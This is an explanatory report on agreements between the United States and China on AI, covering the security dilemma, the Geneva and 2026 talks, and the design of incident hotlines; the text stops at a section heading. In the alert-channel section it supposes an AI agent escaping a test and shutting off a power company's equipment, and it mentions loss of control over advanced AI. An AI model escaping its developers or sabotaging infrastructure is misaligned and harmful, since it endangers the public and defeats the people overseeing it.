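# Agreements between major powers on AI development, military use and data sharing, and whether they lower tensions

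## What these agreements are and how they could lower tension

Agreements between major powers on artificial intelligence (AI) are promises between rival governments about a technology that both are building and each fears the other having. The mildest commit the parties only to keep talking. Others set up a hotline to warn of accidents, restrict military use of AI, limit development of the most powerful systems, or give each side access to the other's test results and data. The central case is the United States and China, whose leaders discussed AI in their 2026 talks.

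An agreement could change relations between two such rivals in four ways, even if neither gives up a territorial claim or stops building AI. Each may learn more about what the other is doing, and each may slow a programme it would otherwise have rushed. Officials may come to know whom to call when something goes wrong, and some goodwill may carry over to other disputes. Whether any of these changes counts as lower tension depends on what one measures.

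### Rivalry, tension and crisis risk

Rivalry is a lasting competition in which two states treat each other as a threat and expect further disputes. Tension is the level of hostility and fear of conflict between them at a given time, and it can fall while the rivalry continues. Crisis risk is the chance that an accident or a misreading sets off a confrontation neither side wanted. An agreement can affect one of these without affecting the others. A hotline might reduce crisis risk even while public hostility between the governments is rising. A friendly summit might lower tension for a while without making an accident less likely.

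Researchers usually track rivalry by counting militarised disputes, meaning incidents in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. By one common rule, two states are enduring rivals once they have had six such disputes within about twenty years. Researchers measure tension with event data. Coders or software turn news reports into records of who did what to whom, score each act from hostile to cooperative, and average the scores by month. Military spending and counts of sanctions and export controls show what governments do rather than what they say, though a military budget can rise because of a third country. Crisis risk is the hardest to measure because confrontations are rare, so analysts rely on judgement and on near misses, such as dangerous encounters between ships or aircraft. A year's event data can look more cooperative even as the number of export controls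 rises.

### Kinds of agreement

Agreements differ in what they cover, how firmly they bind and who takes part. The most useful distinction in coverage is between arms control and confidence-building measures. Arms control limits the number, type, testing or use of military capabilities. Confidence-building measures leave capabilities alone and, according to Fujimoto and Benz (2026) in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, reduce risk through transparency and cooperation. *AI and International Stability* (2021), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, lists transparency, notification and monitoring as the usual tools and notes that a state can take such steps alone. A review of the field, *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), describes scholars turning to norms, confidence-building and communities of experts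 where formal verification of limits proves intractable.

From least to most binding, an agreement can be an informal understanding, a political commitment (a public promise without legal force) or a treaty. Diplomats also distinguish between Track 1 talks, which are between officials, and Track 2 talks, which are between experts who do not speak for their governments. Track 2 talks bind nobody, so participants can try out ideas that an official could not safely voice.

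The reference article *Arms Control and Arms Race* distinguishes deals tailored to one rivalry from general rules meant to cover every country. The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty was a tailored deal that fixed the ratios of battleships among the United States, Britain and Japan. The Hague Conventions of 1899 and 1907 set general rules. There are also supplier cartels, in which the countries that lead in a technology agree not to pass it on. The United States and six of its closest allies, including Japan, set up the Missile Technology Control Regime on this model in 1987.

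| Kind | What the parties promise | Usual form | Usual parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular talks | To meet and explain their policies | Political commitment (Track 1) or none (Track 2) | Two governments, or experts from both |
| Incident channel | To warn of a serious AI failure or attack | Political commitment with an agreed procedure | Two governments |
| Rules for military use | To keep a person in charge of certain decisions, or to spare certain targets | Political commitment, occasionally a treaty | Two rivals, or many states |
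| Limits on development and spread | To cap, pause or withhold powerful models | Treaty or supplier cartel, with checks | The leading AI states |
| Data exchange | To share test results, incident reports or research | Technical arrangement | Governments and their institutes |

An agreement can also move along these scales over time. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, describes one hypothetical route. The American and Chinese heads of state first issue a joint declaration, which includes a pledge not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, banks, hospitals or election systems. Other countries join later. The first step is broad, political and bilateral because two governments with little trust in each other could sign little more than that.

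### The security dilemma in numbers

Two governments may need an agreement even if both want to avoid a race. The standard explanation is the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe and respond in kind. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) uses the British navy before the First World War as an example. Britain needed a fleet large enough to protect its shipping, but a fleet of that size could also cut off German trade and seize German colonies, whatever Britain intended. CNAS describes an AI version, in which a military shortens the testing of a new system because it believes its rival is doing the same.

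A simple example shows how much depends on trust. Two powers each decide whether to hold back on a dangerous line of AI development or race. The table gives one side's payoffs, and the other side faces the same ones.

| | The other holds back | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

Both sides do best if both hold back. Suppose one side thinks the other will hold back with probability *p*. Holding back is worth 4 if the other side does the same and 0 if it races, an average of 4*p*. Racing is worth 3 if the other side holds back and 2 if it races, an average of 2 + *p*. Holding back is therefore the better choice only when *p* is above two-thirds. A government that is 60 per cent sure its rival will hold back will race, even though it would prefer that neither did.

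Now suppose the agreement includes early warning, so that a side left holding back alone finds out in time to recover something and earns 1 instead of 0. Holding back is then worth 1 + 3*p, and a government needs to be only 50 per cent sure that the other side will hold back too. The government that was 60 per cent sure now holds back. Jervis thought the fear of being exploited drove the dilemma more than anything else, so he valued inspection for the warning it gives, even though it cannot guarantee the other side's future intentions.

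If racing alone earns 5 instead, racing is worth 2 + 3*p* and holding back is worth 4*p*. Holding back would be better only if *p* exceeded 2, which is impossible for a probability. Even with early warning, holding back is worth only 1 + 3*p*, which is always less than 2 + 3*p*. The agreement therefore needs penalties. A penalty that takes 2 off the lone racer's gain restores the original game with its two-thirds threshold. If a cheat expects to escape punishment half the time, the penalty has to be 4.

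Game theorists call the version with a 3 an assurance game or stag hunt, after Rousseau's hunters, who can trap a stag only if none of them runs off after a rabbit. The version with a 5 is a prisoner's dilemma. Using assurance games to explain the security dilemma goes back to Jervis, and the political scientist Andrew Kydd fully formalized the idea in his 2005 book on trust and mistrust between states. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024), in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, state the general rule for payoffs scaled so that mutual peace is worth 1 and mutual conflict 0. Peace can hold only if neither side puts the chance that the other is irredeemably aggressive above (1 − *g*)/(1 − *g* + *l*), where *g* is the payoff from being aggressive towards a peaceful rival and *l* is the loss from being peaceful towards an aggressive one. On this scale, the example has *g* = ½ and *l* = 1,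 so the limit is one-third.

Trust also has to be mutual. If one state doubts the other, it arms, and the other foresees this and arms too, however much it initially trusted its rival. Even when both states' trust passes the threshold, restraint is possible but not certain, because racing is still the best response to a rival that races.

Two papers disagree about which game the AI powers are in. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models a prisoner's dilemma. Each state cares about its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's, so any state that slows down for safety loses ground, and both end up at the lowest level of safety they can get away with. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues for the assurance game. If superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would give its owner a decisive military advantage, which is the reason to race for it, then a rival also has reason to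 attack the project before it succeeds, and losing control of the system would be catastrophic for the state that built it.

The second argument seems stronger, at least as a point about the payoffs. The first model produces a prisoner's dilemma almost directly because it leaves absolute safety out of what states want. When safety is included, leaders who believe that racing alone carries more than a one-in-five chance of a disaster that leaves them with 0 will see its expected value drop from 5 to below 4, which makes the game a stag hunt again. But this depends on what leaders believe. A government that considers loss of control a remote risk will still value racing alone at close to 5, and reassurance from its rival will not change its choice.

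### Why AI is harder than missiles

Negotiators developed most arms control practices for weapons that governments owned and inspectors could count. Fujimoto and Benz, drawing on an essay by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, point out that private companies are driving AI development, that AI is digital and needs far less visible infrastructure than a nuclear arsenal, and that it changes faster than diplomats can negotiate. AI is also a general-purpose technology, more like the combustion engine than the missile, so a limit on military AI would also affect hospitals and banks. CNAS warns that governments may find it harder to judge each other's strength as military power moves into software, though it acknowledges that AI-assisted intelligence could also make military power easier to see. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) reports that Chinese military researchers consistently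 treated the capabilities of Google DeepMind, the company behind the Go-playing system AlphaGo, as an extension of American state power. A company's product launch can therefore look like a government action, and a government may be unable to promise restraint on behalf of firms it does not control. All this tends to lower *p* in the example.

### Four routes from agreement to lower tension

Agreements could lower tension most directly by giving each side better information. Acemoglu and Wolitzky distinguish mistrust (doubt about what the rival wants or can do), misperception (misreading what it did) and misunderstanding (not knowing how it read one's own actions). They illustrate misunderstanding with Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan as Speaker of the US House, which most Americans saw as consistent with existing policy and China saw as a significant escalation. In their model, two states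 interact repeatedly, and one sometimes mistakes a peaceful move for a hostile one. If both know the mistake happened, two peaceful states eventually learn that neither is aggressive and settle into cooperation. If only the mistaken side saw the false signal, the other can't tell that the hostile reply was a response to an error, and the two can fall into permanent conflict. The model illustrates a mechanism but doesn't predict what governments will do, because its states consider only the current round and real governments presumably look further ahead. It is still a good argument for an incident channel, an agreed line and procedure for warning of a serious AI failure or attack. Such a channel can't prevent a misreading, but it lets the side whose action was harmless find out how its rival interpreted it.

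Mutual restraint limits the behaviour that alarms each side. In the economic model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a leading AI power that pauses alone exposes itself to a rival that keeps going. If two powers pause together and continue their safety research, both gain from lower catastrophe risk and lower development costs, and neither falls behind the other. The deal can last only while each country's gain from the pause at least covers the cost of monitoring the other closely enough to make cheating unattractive. A less ambitious agreement, such as one not to shorten tests of military systems, might remove some of the same fear and require less inspection.

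The benefit of working contact between officials is harder to establish. Defenders of negotiation in *Arms Control and Arms Race* argue that it lets states learn about each other, correct exaggerated images of the enemy, and come to see their interests as more compatible. *The Puzzle of Trust in IR*, a London School of Economics thesis, makes a similar case for the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, crediting its standing dialogue with a "propensity to trust" among members. But Russia and Ukraine were both members when Russia invaded in 2022, so years of dialogue do not guarantee peace. It seems safer to claim only that officials who already know their counterparts can sort out an ambiguous incident faster than strangers can.

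The most hopeful route is spillover, in which cooperation on AI makes the two sides more willing to cooperate on other issues, such as trade or Taiwan. It relies on costly signals, which are actions that a hostile state would find too risky to fake. Kydd (2000) showed in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* that such signals can reassure a rival if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of mutual cooperation. Small first steps help because each side can see what the other did before risking more. But steps that are too small don't reassure, because a hostile state would also make a promise that required no sacrifice.

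Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, tested this on 321 people, almost all of them undergraduates. They paired the players at random, gave each either "benign" payoffs (a stag hunt) or "hostile" ones (a prisoner's dilemma), and told them the odds that their partner was benign. The pairs played a first round at varying stakes and a second at fixed stakes. The mechanism worked as predicted. At the lowest first-round stakes, benign players made fewer than 60 per cent of the cooperative moves, so cooperation revealed little; at the highest stakes they made nearly 85 per cent, but few players cooperated. Intermediate stakes worked best. Even then, when players started with only a one-in-three chance that their partner was benign, pairs in which both were benign ended in conflict 60 to 80 per cent of the time. Kydd's theory holds that initial mistrust should be no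 obstacle to peaceful states if they choose the right first step. Students playing for a dollar are very different from heads of state, but the test made spillover easier in one respect, because trust only had to carry over to the next round of the same game. In AI diplomacy, it would have to carry over to a different dispute.

### How an agreement could make things worse

Critics of arms control have long worried that agreements give false reassurance. If one party is preparing to attack, an agreement encourages the other to lower defences it should be raising. Jervis took this danger seriously, even though he thought the security dilemma explained a good deal of conflict. British leaders in the 1930s, convinced that misunderstanding had helped cause the First World War, treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances. Sincere promises can also mislead, and Patell and Guest call one way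 this happens the type-shift problem. Leaders are replaced, and a leader may change when overwhelming power comes within reach, so an honest pledge today is weak evidence of what a government will do once it has far stronger AI.

The danger from cheating depends as much on when it happens as on whether it is detected. In Gan's example, a country that starts six months behind and breaks a pause on the first day would need 12 months to reach the level at which the leader paused. If it broke the pause after two years, it would need fewer than six, because its compute (the processing power used to train and run AI) would have kept growing in the meantime. The time left to respond therefore shrinks as the pause goes on, and after about 19 months cooperation is no longer worth its monitoring costs. These figures come from an illustrative scenario, so the trend matters more than the exact date.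 Even if cheating is detected, no treaty makes punishment automatic, and the injured party still has to decide whether to restart its own programme, impose sanctions or let the breach pass.

An agreement can also create disputes over compliance. Once governments agree to a pause, a large training run in a rival's data centre, previously ordinary competition, becomes a possible violation, and the evidence will often be ambiguous. Governments may refuse inspections, partly because inspectors can learn secrets while checking compliance. A government that knows its rival will refuse may demand inspections anyway, then blame the rival when the talks fail. Such negotiations can leave both governments more hostile than before.

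## Official talks between the United States and China

Regular talks require less of governments than any other kind of agreement, but the United States and China have struggled to sustain them. Their officials held one formal meeting on AI under President Joe Biden, in Geneva in May 2024. The next was in New York in September 2026, under President Donald Trump.

### How an official dialogue works

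An official dialogue starts with a mandate for officials to discuss a broad subject, usually a sentence or two that leaders agree on at a summit. Each government then chooses a lead agency. The choice matters because a foreign ministry tends to treat AI as one part of the wider relationship, a national security staff as a source of danger, and a finance ministry as part of a trade deal. The lead agency picks the delegation and negotiates the agenda with its counterpart. Settling the agenda can take weeks, because a question one side considers technical, such as how to test a model's hacking ability, may seem to the other like intelligence gathering.

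After a meeting, each government usually publishes a readout, its own short account of the discussion. The two readouts may differ, and outsiders often have no other source. Whether one meeting leads to another depends on practical arrangements, such as a date for the next session and an official on each side responsible for acting on what the delegations discussed. Neither the readouts nor these arrangements are legally binding, so a new administration can let a dialogue lapse without formally leaving it.

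### Geneva, May 2024

Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold the first dialogue when they met in San Francisco in November 2023, and the delegations met on 14 May 2024. The White House National Security Council and the State Department led for the United States. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led for China. The science ministry, the economic planning commission, the internet regulator and the industry ministry took part in supporting roles.

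The meeting produced no joint statement, project or rule. American officials called it "candid and constructive" and raised the misuse of AI, including by China. Chinese officials called it "in-depth, professional, and constructive" and objected to American restrictions on their AI sector, including controls on chips. China also wanted the United Nations to be at the centre of global AI rules, but the Americans did not endorse this.

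MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, and Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, blame a mismatch between the delegations in Geneva. They say the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks in detail, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. But Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a study of the agencies involved, describes technical expertise at the talks as "sorely lacking".

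Both accounts can be right. The American team knew technology policy and came to discuss specific risks, but it did not come from the institutions that test models. China's list of supporting agencies suggests that it had some technical expertise available but chose not to have technical agencies lead its delegation. The two sides seem to have differed mainly over the purpose of the meeting, and better-matched delegations would have resolved only part of that difference.

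Six months later, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. As of mid-2026, the Asia Society study counted this as the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. It is unclear how much the Geneva talks contributed. The newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* credits them with producing the statement, but MacCarthy and Schonander argue that each government already held the policy for its own reasons and that the two had only to negotiate when and where to announce it.

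### The two-year gap and the Beijing summit

The Geneva channel ended after Trump returned to office in January 2025. The Asia Society study attributes this mainly to staffing, because diplomats and White House staff ran the channel rather than institutions with lasting technical capacity and authority. Staffing can't fully explain it, since a president who wanted the talks could have found new people to run them. Geopolitechs describes the new administration as lukewarm about AI safety talks and far more concerned with chip controls.

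Interest revived in April 2026, when the American company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software flaws and that it would not release the model publicly. MacCarthy and Schonander call this the turning point. Anthropic also refused a Chinese think tank's request for access, so Beijing had reason to worry about a capability it could not examine. Singer also points to a change in China, where Shanghai AI Lab had developed its own tests for extreme risks. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark described the results as similar to his company's.

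Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. On 19 May, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun announced that the two leaders had agreed to launch a government-to-government dialogue on AI. The White House made no matching announcement, though Trump and his Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, more or less confirmed it in television interviews. Trump told Fox News that it was "a little hard" to put up guardrails while competing, but that he wanted some. Bessent described a protocol of best practices to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. He suggested that talks could begin within four to eight weeks, but they took about four months to start.

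Some people in each country thought the other side needed the talks more. Trump said in the same interview that America was leading "by a lot". Asia Times reported that Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted to talk because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. In July, former American officials recommended the dialogue for the insight it would give into China's advances and vulnerabilities (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). That may be a good reason for Washington to attend, but it also gives Beijing a reason to send people who will reveal very little.

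### New York and Washington, September 2026

The talks resumed on 20 September in New York, where Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng to prepare for Xi's visit. eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026) reported that the economic officials discussed a communication channel for AI concerns. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), a spokesman for China's Commerce Ministry said four days later that this had been the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism. The same round also covered tariff cuts and new councils on trade and investment. China's Foreign Ministry had led the AI dialogue in 2024 and announced it in May, but it was now part of the trade talks.

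The Washington summit followed later that week. The White House published a fact sheet late on 25 September, and China's Foreign Ministry issued a one-page readout the next day. Their passages on AI differ slightly.

| Point | White House | Chinese texts |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super intelligence" or "SI", a term both sides are said to have agreed on | "Artificial intelligence" |
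| Forum | A US-China SI Dialogue | A China-US AI dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next meeting | By November | In November |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A communication channel for AI incidents |

The White House wording comes from Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), the Chinese wording from China Economic Net's commentary on the agreement, *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026), and the November date from ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026). Both governments promised the same two things, a forum and a channel. "By November" is slightly looser than "in November", since an October meeting would have satisfied it. The word "next" makes sense only if the New York talks count as the first session.

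The difference in names is probably cosmetic, but it could matter in a dispute. The White House uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, whereas researchers usually reserve the word for systems far beyond human ability. China seems to treat it as Trump's own term, since in its account of the leaders' November meeting Xi speaks of artificial intelligence and Trump of super intelligence. A government wanting to avoid reporting an accident with an ordinary model could argue that it was not an SI incident, and Berkowitz notes that neither side had made clear which incidents would qualify.

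The two governments also have different aims for the dialogue. On 28 September, Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026) quoted Guo describing it as part of building a relationship of "constructive strategic stability" and repeating that the United Nations should play the central role in governing AI. China had taken much the same position in Geneva. Trump said during the September summit that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

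Who would run the dialogue remained vague. On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked the Foreign Ministry when the first meeting of the new mechanism would take place and whether senior officials would attend. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, suggested asking the "competent department", according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*

### Shenzhen and the exchange due in November

IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026) reported that on 10 November Marco Rubio, the Secretary of State, said the two sides had talked "at a technical level" and heard each other's perspective, but had nothing to announce. Bessent sounded more confident in a speech in New York the same day. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he said the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, which was meant to "prevent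 a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, alongside a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Yicai's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026) gives the Chinese account. Xi called for more communication to guard against AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control. Trump listed super intelligence, farm products and energy as areas for closer cooperation. The leaders agreed to draw up an action plan for the whole relationship. He Lifeng, the foreign minister Wang Yi, and Cai Qi, a member of the Communist Party's top leadership, also attended. In July, MacCarthy and Schonander had repeated a rumour that Cai might lead China's side of the AI dialogue, but his presence at a leaders' meeting does little to confirm it. Bessent said the next day that the presidents had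 also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI.

It is unclear whether the promised session of the dialogue took place. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article proposing that the talks turn to what developers must do before releasing a system, still described the next meeting as set for November. No public account published by that day gives a meeting date, a list of delegates or a result. Officials may have met without announcing it, or the governments may count the Shenzhen summit or the technical conversations Rubio mentioned as the promised exchange. On this evidence, the revived dialogue has had one confirmed session, in New York.

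Trump and Xi plan to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the issues left for that meeting include tariff cuts on about $30 billion of each country's goods and the future of their tariff truce. Rubio expected AI to come up there too but did not mention any agreement ready to sign.

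### Exchange or negotiation

Experts disagree about what such a dialogue should try to do, especially whether one side's restraint should depend on the other's. MacCarthy and Schonander think it should not. They want specialists from both governments to meet regularly and share how they test for a few dangers, such as help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, and errors that could damage critical infrastructure. Neither side would owe the other anything in return. They call this approach "parallel", a word they take from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. Each government would adopt a safeguard because it considered the safeguard sensible, as both did with the nuclear statement in Lima. The talks would not cover export controls, pressure on China's open-source models or Chinese access to American models. Singer also wants the two sides to discuss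 testing, but without revealing details such as how they prompt a model into disclosing sensitive data.

The Geneva talks are an awkward precedent for this approach, because the Chinese delegates brought up the subject of chips even though the two sides were only exchanging views and didn't have to strike a bargain. MacCarthy and Schonander want each government to send senior officials together with real technical experts. That would help, but a delegation could still be instructed to talk about something else.

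Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, has a more ambitious proposal. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, he wants safety agreements that would probably limit how China develops AI, in return for "modest constraints" on American capabilities. He also favours tighter export controls to keep the American lead as large as possible, and would exclude these controls from the talks. Together, these measures would restrict China more than the United States. The Geneva talks suggest that Beijing would ask for chips in return, which McGuire's approach rules out. Mutual limits would ease each side's fear of the other's programme more than an exchange of methods would, but it is difficult to see why China would accept these.

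Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, thinks the dialogue could become a mechanism for managing crises, with red lines around AI-enabled cyber operations, biosecurity, autonomous military escalation, model theft and use by third parties. The Geneva delegations drew no red lines, and the one the presidents drew in Lima required neither side to change anything. Several of the subjects Triolo lists are harder to agree on because they concern things one government accuses the other of doing. According to the Asia Society study, Chinese cyber operations against American infrastructure make even a discussion of AI in cyber defence sensitive.

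Chinese scholars have their own positions, which are not official policy. Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, considers a sweeping framework unrealistic. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026), she proposes starting with misuse by non-state actors, then setting up a joint working group on malfunctions in frontier models and discussing social effects such as risks to children. She criticises Washington for seeking talks while treating Chinese AI as a strategic threat, and Beijing for never saying publicly what it wants from them. The second criticism fits the Geneva talks, where, according to Singer, the Chinese delegation was mainly interested in export controls. Xiao also asks both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a meeting. The US Commerce Department tightened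 its chip rules on 16 November, but the leaders still met in Shenzhen three days later, so her condition may matter less for summits than for the technical sessions she cares about.

Sun Chenghao, at the same centre, would build on the Lima statement by bringing in Britain, France, Russia and the United Nations and adding detailed methods for assessing and controlling risk. He thinks a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic, so under his plan the two sides would have to agree which uses are acceptable. He also wants them to discuss loss of control over AI agents, terrorist misuse and the effects on employment. His plan has the advantage of starting from something the two governments have already agreed. But the Lima statement required no change of policy. Operational rules would require officials who understand nuclear command, and neither government put its arms control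 specialists in charge in Geneva.

Cai Cuihong, of Fudan University in Shanghai, sets out three principles. First, exchange should be reciprocal, covering incident reports and model-testing methods, and China would not accept "being folded passively" into frameworks that the United States defines alone. Second, the agenda should be limited to high-risk subjects, so that security does not become an excuse to restrict civilian AI or scientific exchange. Third, the process should stay open to the Global South. The Geneva talks support her first concern, because an American delegation that raises China's misuse of AI in a discussion of shared risks can seem to be judging China instead of engaging in a reciprocal exchange. Her third principle would be hard to satisfy in a dialogue between two governments, and it reopens the disagreement over the United Nations that the Geneva talks left unresolved.

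Xiao and Cai largely agree with MacCarthy and Schonander on what to discuss first. One failed meeting is some evidence, though not conclusive, for beginning with exchange, which needs the least trust. An exchange of testing methods might correct a misreading of the other side's programme, but it would not restrain either side. By Kydd's reasoning about costly signals, it would also reveal little about intentions, because neither side would give up much by taking part.

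### Expertise and authority

Any substantive agreement would also need officials able to carry it out. The Asia Society study describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both governments, where the people who know how to test frontier models mostly lack the power to make decisions, while those who have it can't judge the tests. Even if American and Chinese evaluators agreed on a method for measuring whether a model helps people build biological weapons, the American evaluators could not require a company to use it or delay the release of a model that failed.

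The largest pool of such expertise in the US government is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department. Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google voluntarily give it access to their models. Its position is insecure. In April 2026 the White House pushed out its new head, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked for Anthropic, and in June officials reportedly told the centre to pause publication of its evaluations. Other agencies also have relevant expertise. The Energy Department's nuclear security agency has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a classified setting since April 2024. The National Security Agency has expertise in cyber operations, and the State Department has an arms control bureau. An executive order of June 2026 began to connect some of these bodies through classified testing of models before release, but the testing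 is voluntary and mainly concerns cyber capabilities.

China divides responsibility for AI among its internet regulator, several economic ministries, the foreign and security ministries, the military and newer technical networks. The Asia Society study finds no Chinese body with clear authority to evaluate the risks of frontier models. Xiao describes a wider "expertise-authority gap", in which companies and universities hold much of the best knowledge, so a delegation might lack it even if every agency cooperated. Singer wants the US government to work closely with developers while remembering that they have their own interests.

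Using the trade channel gives the dialogue political access that technical bodies lack, because Bessent has Trump's confidence and He Lifeng is a vice-premier. But Treasury has not traditionally had a major role in AI and has only a small staff to coordinate everyone else. The two countries also bargain over tariffs in the trade talks, which makes it harder to keep AI safety separate from concessions on other issues, as McGuire, MacCarthy and Schonander all want.

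The Asia Society study suggests that this bureaucratic weakness may be a more immediate constraint than mistrust. It estimates that a layered arrangement, with technical channels under political supervision, will take one to two years of work. The weakness explains why agreement between leaders produces so little at lower levels. It explains less well why Washington let the first channel lapse or why Trump hesitates over guardrails, since a president who wanted results could reorganise the agencies.

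### What Track 2 talks have contributed

Scientists from both countries have kept talking without a government mandate. The best-known forum, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, brings together leading Chinese and Western researchers. According to Xiao, this forum and a growing number of other Track 2 dialogues already cover many of the technical questions about misuse that officials would face. She considers the remaining obstacles mainly political.

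It is hard to tell what official talks have taken from these meetings. At Davos in January 2026, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for a new Track 1 dialogue. On 12 May Xiao proposed, among other things, technical exchanges on safety evaluation and a way to communicate about AI incidents. By September the governments had agreed on an incident channel, and by November Bessent was promising an exchange on testing. The meetings may have influenced these steps, but the order of events doesn't establish that they did. Singer and others in Washington were also recommending talks on testing, and Mythos had given both governments their own reasons to talk.

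Track 2 talks can more reliably offer practice in comparing methods. Yet Xiao reports that Chinese and American researchers have less and less direct contact, and that they need assurance that taking part will not make later travel or academic exchange harder. She recommends meeting online or in third countries. If researchers stay away, official delegations will find fewer people who have already worked through a testing problem with someone from the other side.

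## Incident alerts and military hotlines

Washington and Beijing agreed on an incident channel in September 2026. On 12 November, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) described it as a direct line, still under development, for serious incidents involving each country's models. The two governments can already call each other, so the value of a new line depends on its procedures.

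### The parts of an alert channel

Suppose an AI agent run by a Chinese company escapes from a test and starts switching off equipment at an American power company. American engineers see an intrusion coming from Chinese servers. If officials in Beijing know about the escape, they could tell Washington that nobody ordered the intrusion. That message will help only if the two governments have already settled some practical matters.

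An incident hotline needs a trigger, a rule for which events call for a message. Elmgren and Koh, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, propose using the line for sudden events in which an AI system's malfunction, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and demands an urgent, large-scale response. They exclude slow problems, such as a gradual decline in a model's performance, and attacks that clearly come from a state. This high threshold keeps minor events off the line, but officials often can't judge an incident's scale in its first hours. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, wrote eight criteria for escalating an AI incident and tested them on ten cases, ranging from cyberattacks to psychological harm. They found that some design patterns make such criteria systematically miss incidents, and that the criteria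 depend on supporting infrastructure, including agreed definitions. Without those definitions, two governments could adopt the same trigger wording and still send warnings about different events.

Someone must also have the authority to send the message. Elmgren and Koh suggest pairing the State Department with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and China's Foreign Ministry with the country's internet regulator. They model this on the American Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, which has a State Department official as director and a serving military officer as deputy. The diplomats would make the warning official, and the technical agencies could answer questions about it. Elmgren and Koh would also accept the Chinese regulator as the lead, so that a warning reaches experts without first going up the political chain.

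The message should be plain and factual. It needs to cover which system was involved, what the system did and when, what it affected, whether it is still running and what the recipient should do. Elmgren and Koh would exclude accusations, intelligence and arguments about AI policy. They recommend a standard template based on existing ones, such as the OECD's reporting framework for AI incidents, so that both sides use the same categories.

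There should be separate deadlines for acknowledging an alert and explaining what happened. A duty officer can confirm receipt within minutes, since this commits the government to nothing, while engineers may need days to find the cause. Existing channels can be slow. A call on the Defense Telephone Link between the two defence ministries takes 48 hours' notice to set up, according to Elmgren and Koh.

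The recipient also has to know that the warning is genuine. Software can now imitate an official's voice, and a forged alert could start the crisis the channel is meant to prevent. The usual protections are a dedicated encrypted circuit, frequent test messages and a call-back number agreed in advance. After the first exchange, technical staff need a way to keep talking until the sender has stopped the system, and a forum to review the incident later.

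### What the September agreement settled

The public terms cover very little of this.

| Part of the channel | Public terms, September 2026 | Most useful proposal or precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | "SI incidents" or "AI incidents", with no definition | A sudden danger that needs an urgent, large-scale response |
| Sender | The two governments, with no office named | Foreign ministries paired with technical agencies |
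| Content | None | Technical facts, without accusations |
| Time to reply | None | Acknowledgement at once, explanation later |
| Authentication | None | Encrypted circuits and constant testing |
| Follow-up | None, apart from the separate dialogue | Consultation and review after each incident |

Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, reported that Bessent had proposed a notification system for incidents that could threaten national security, without explaining how it would work. The White House did not include this threshold for alerts in its fact sheet.

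Washington has been clearer about what it will not accept. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, supported the dialogue but said that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". That limit would rule out an international body with power to demand reports, but a voluntary line between two governments is well within it.

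### A standing dialogue on a naval model

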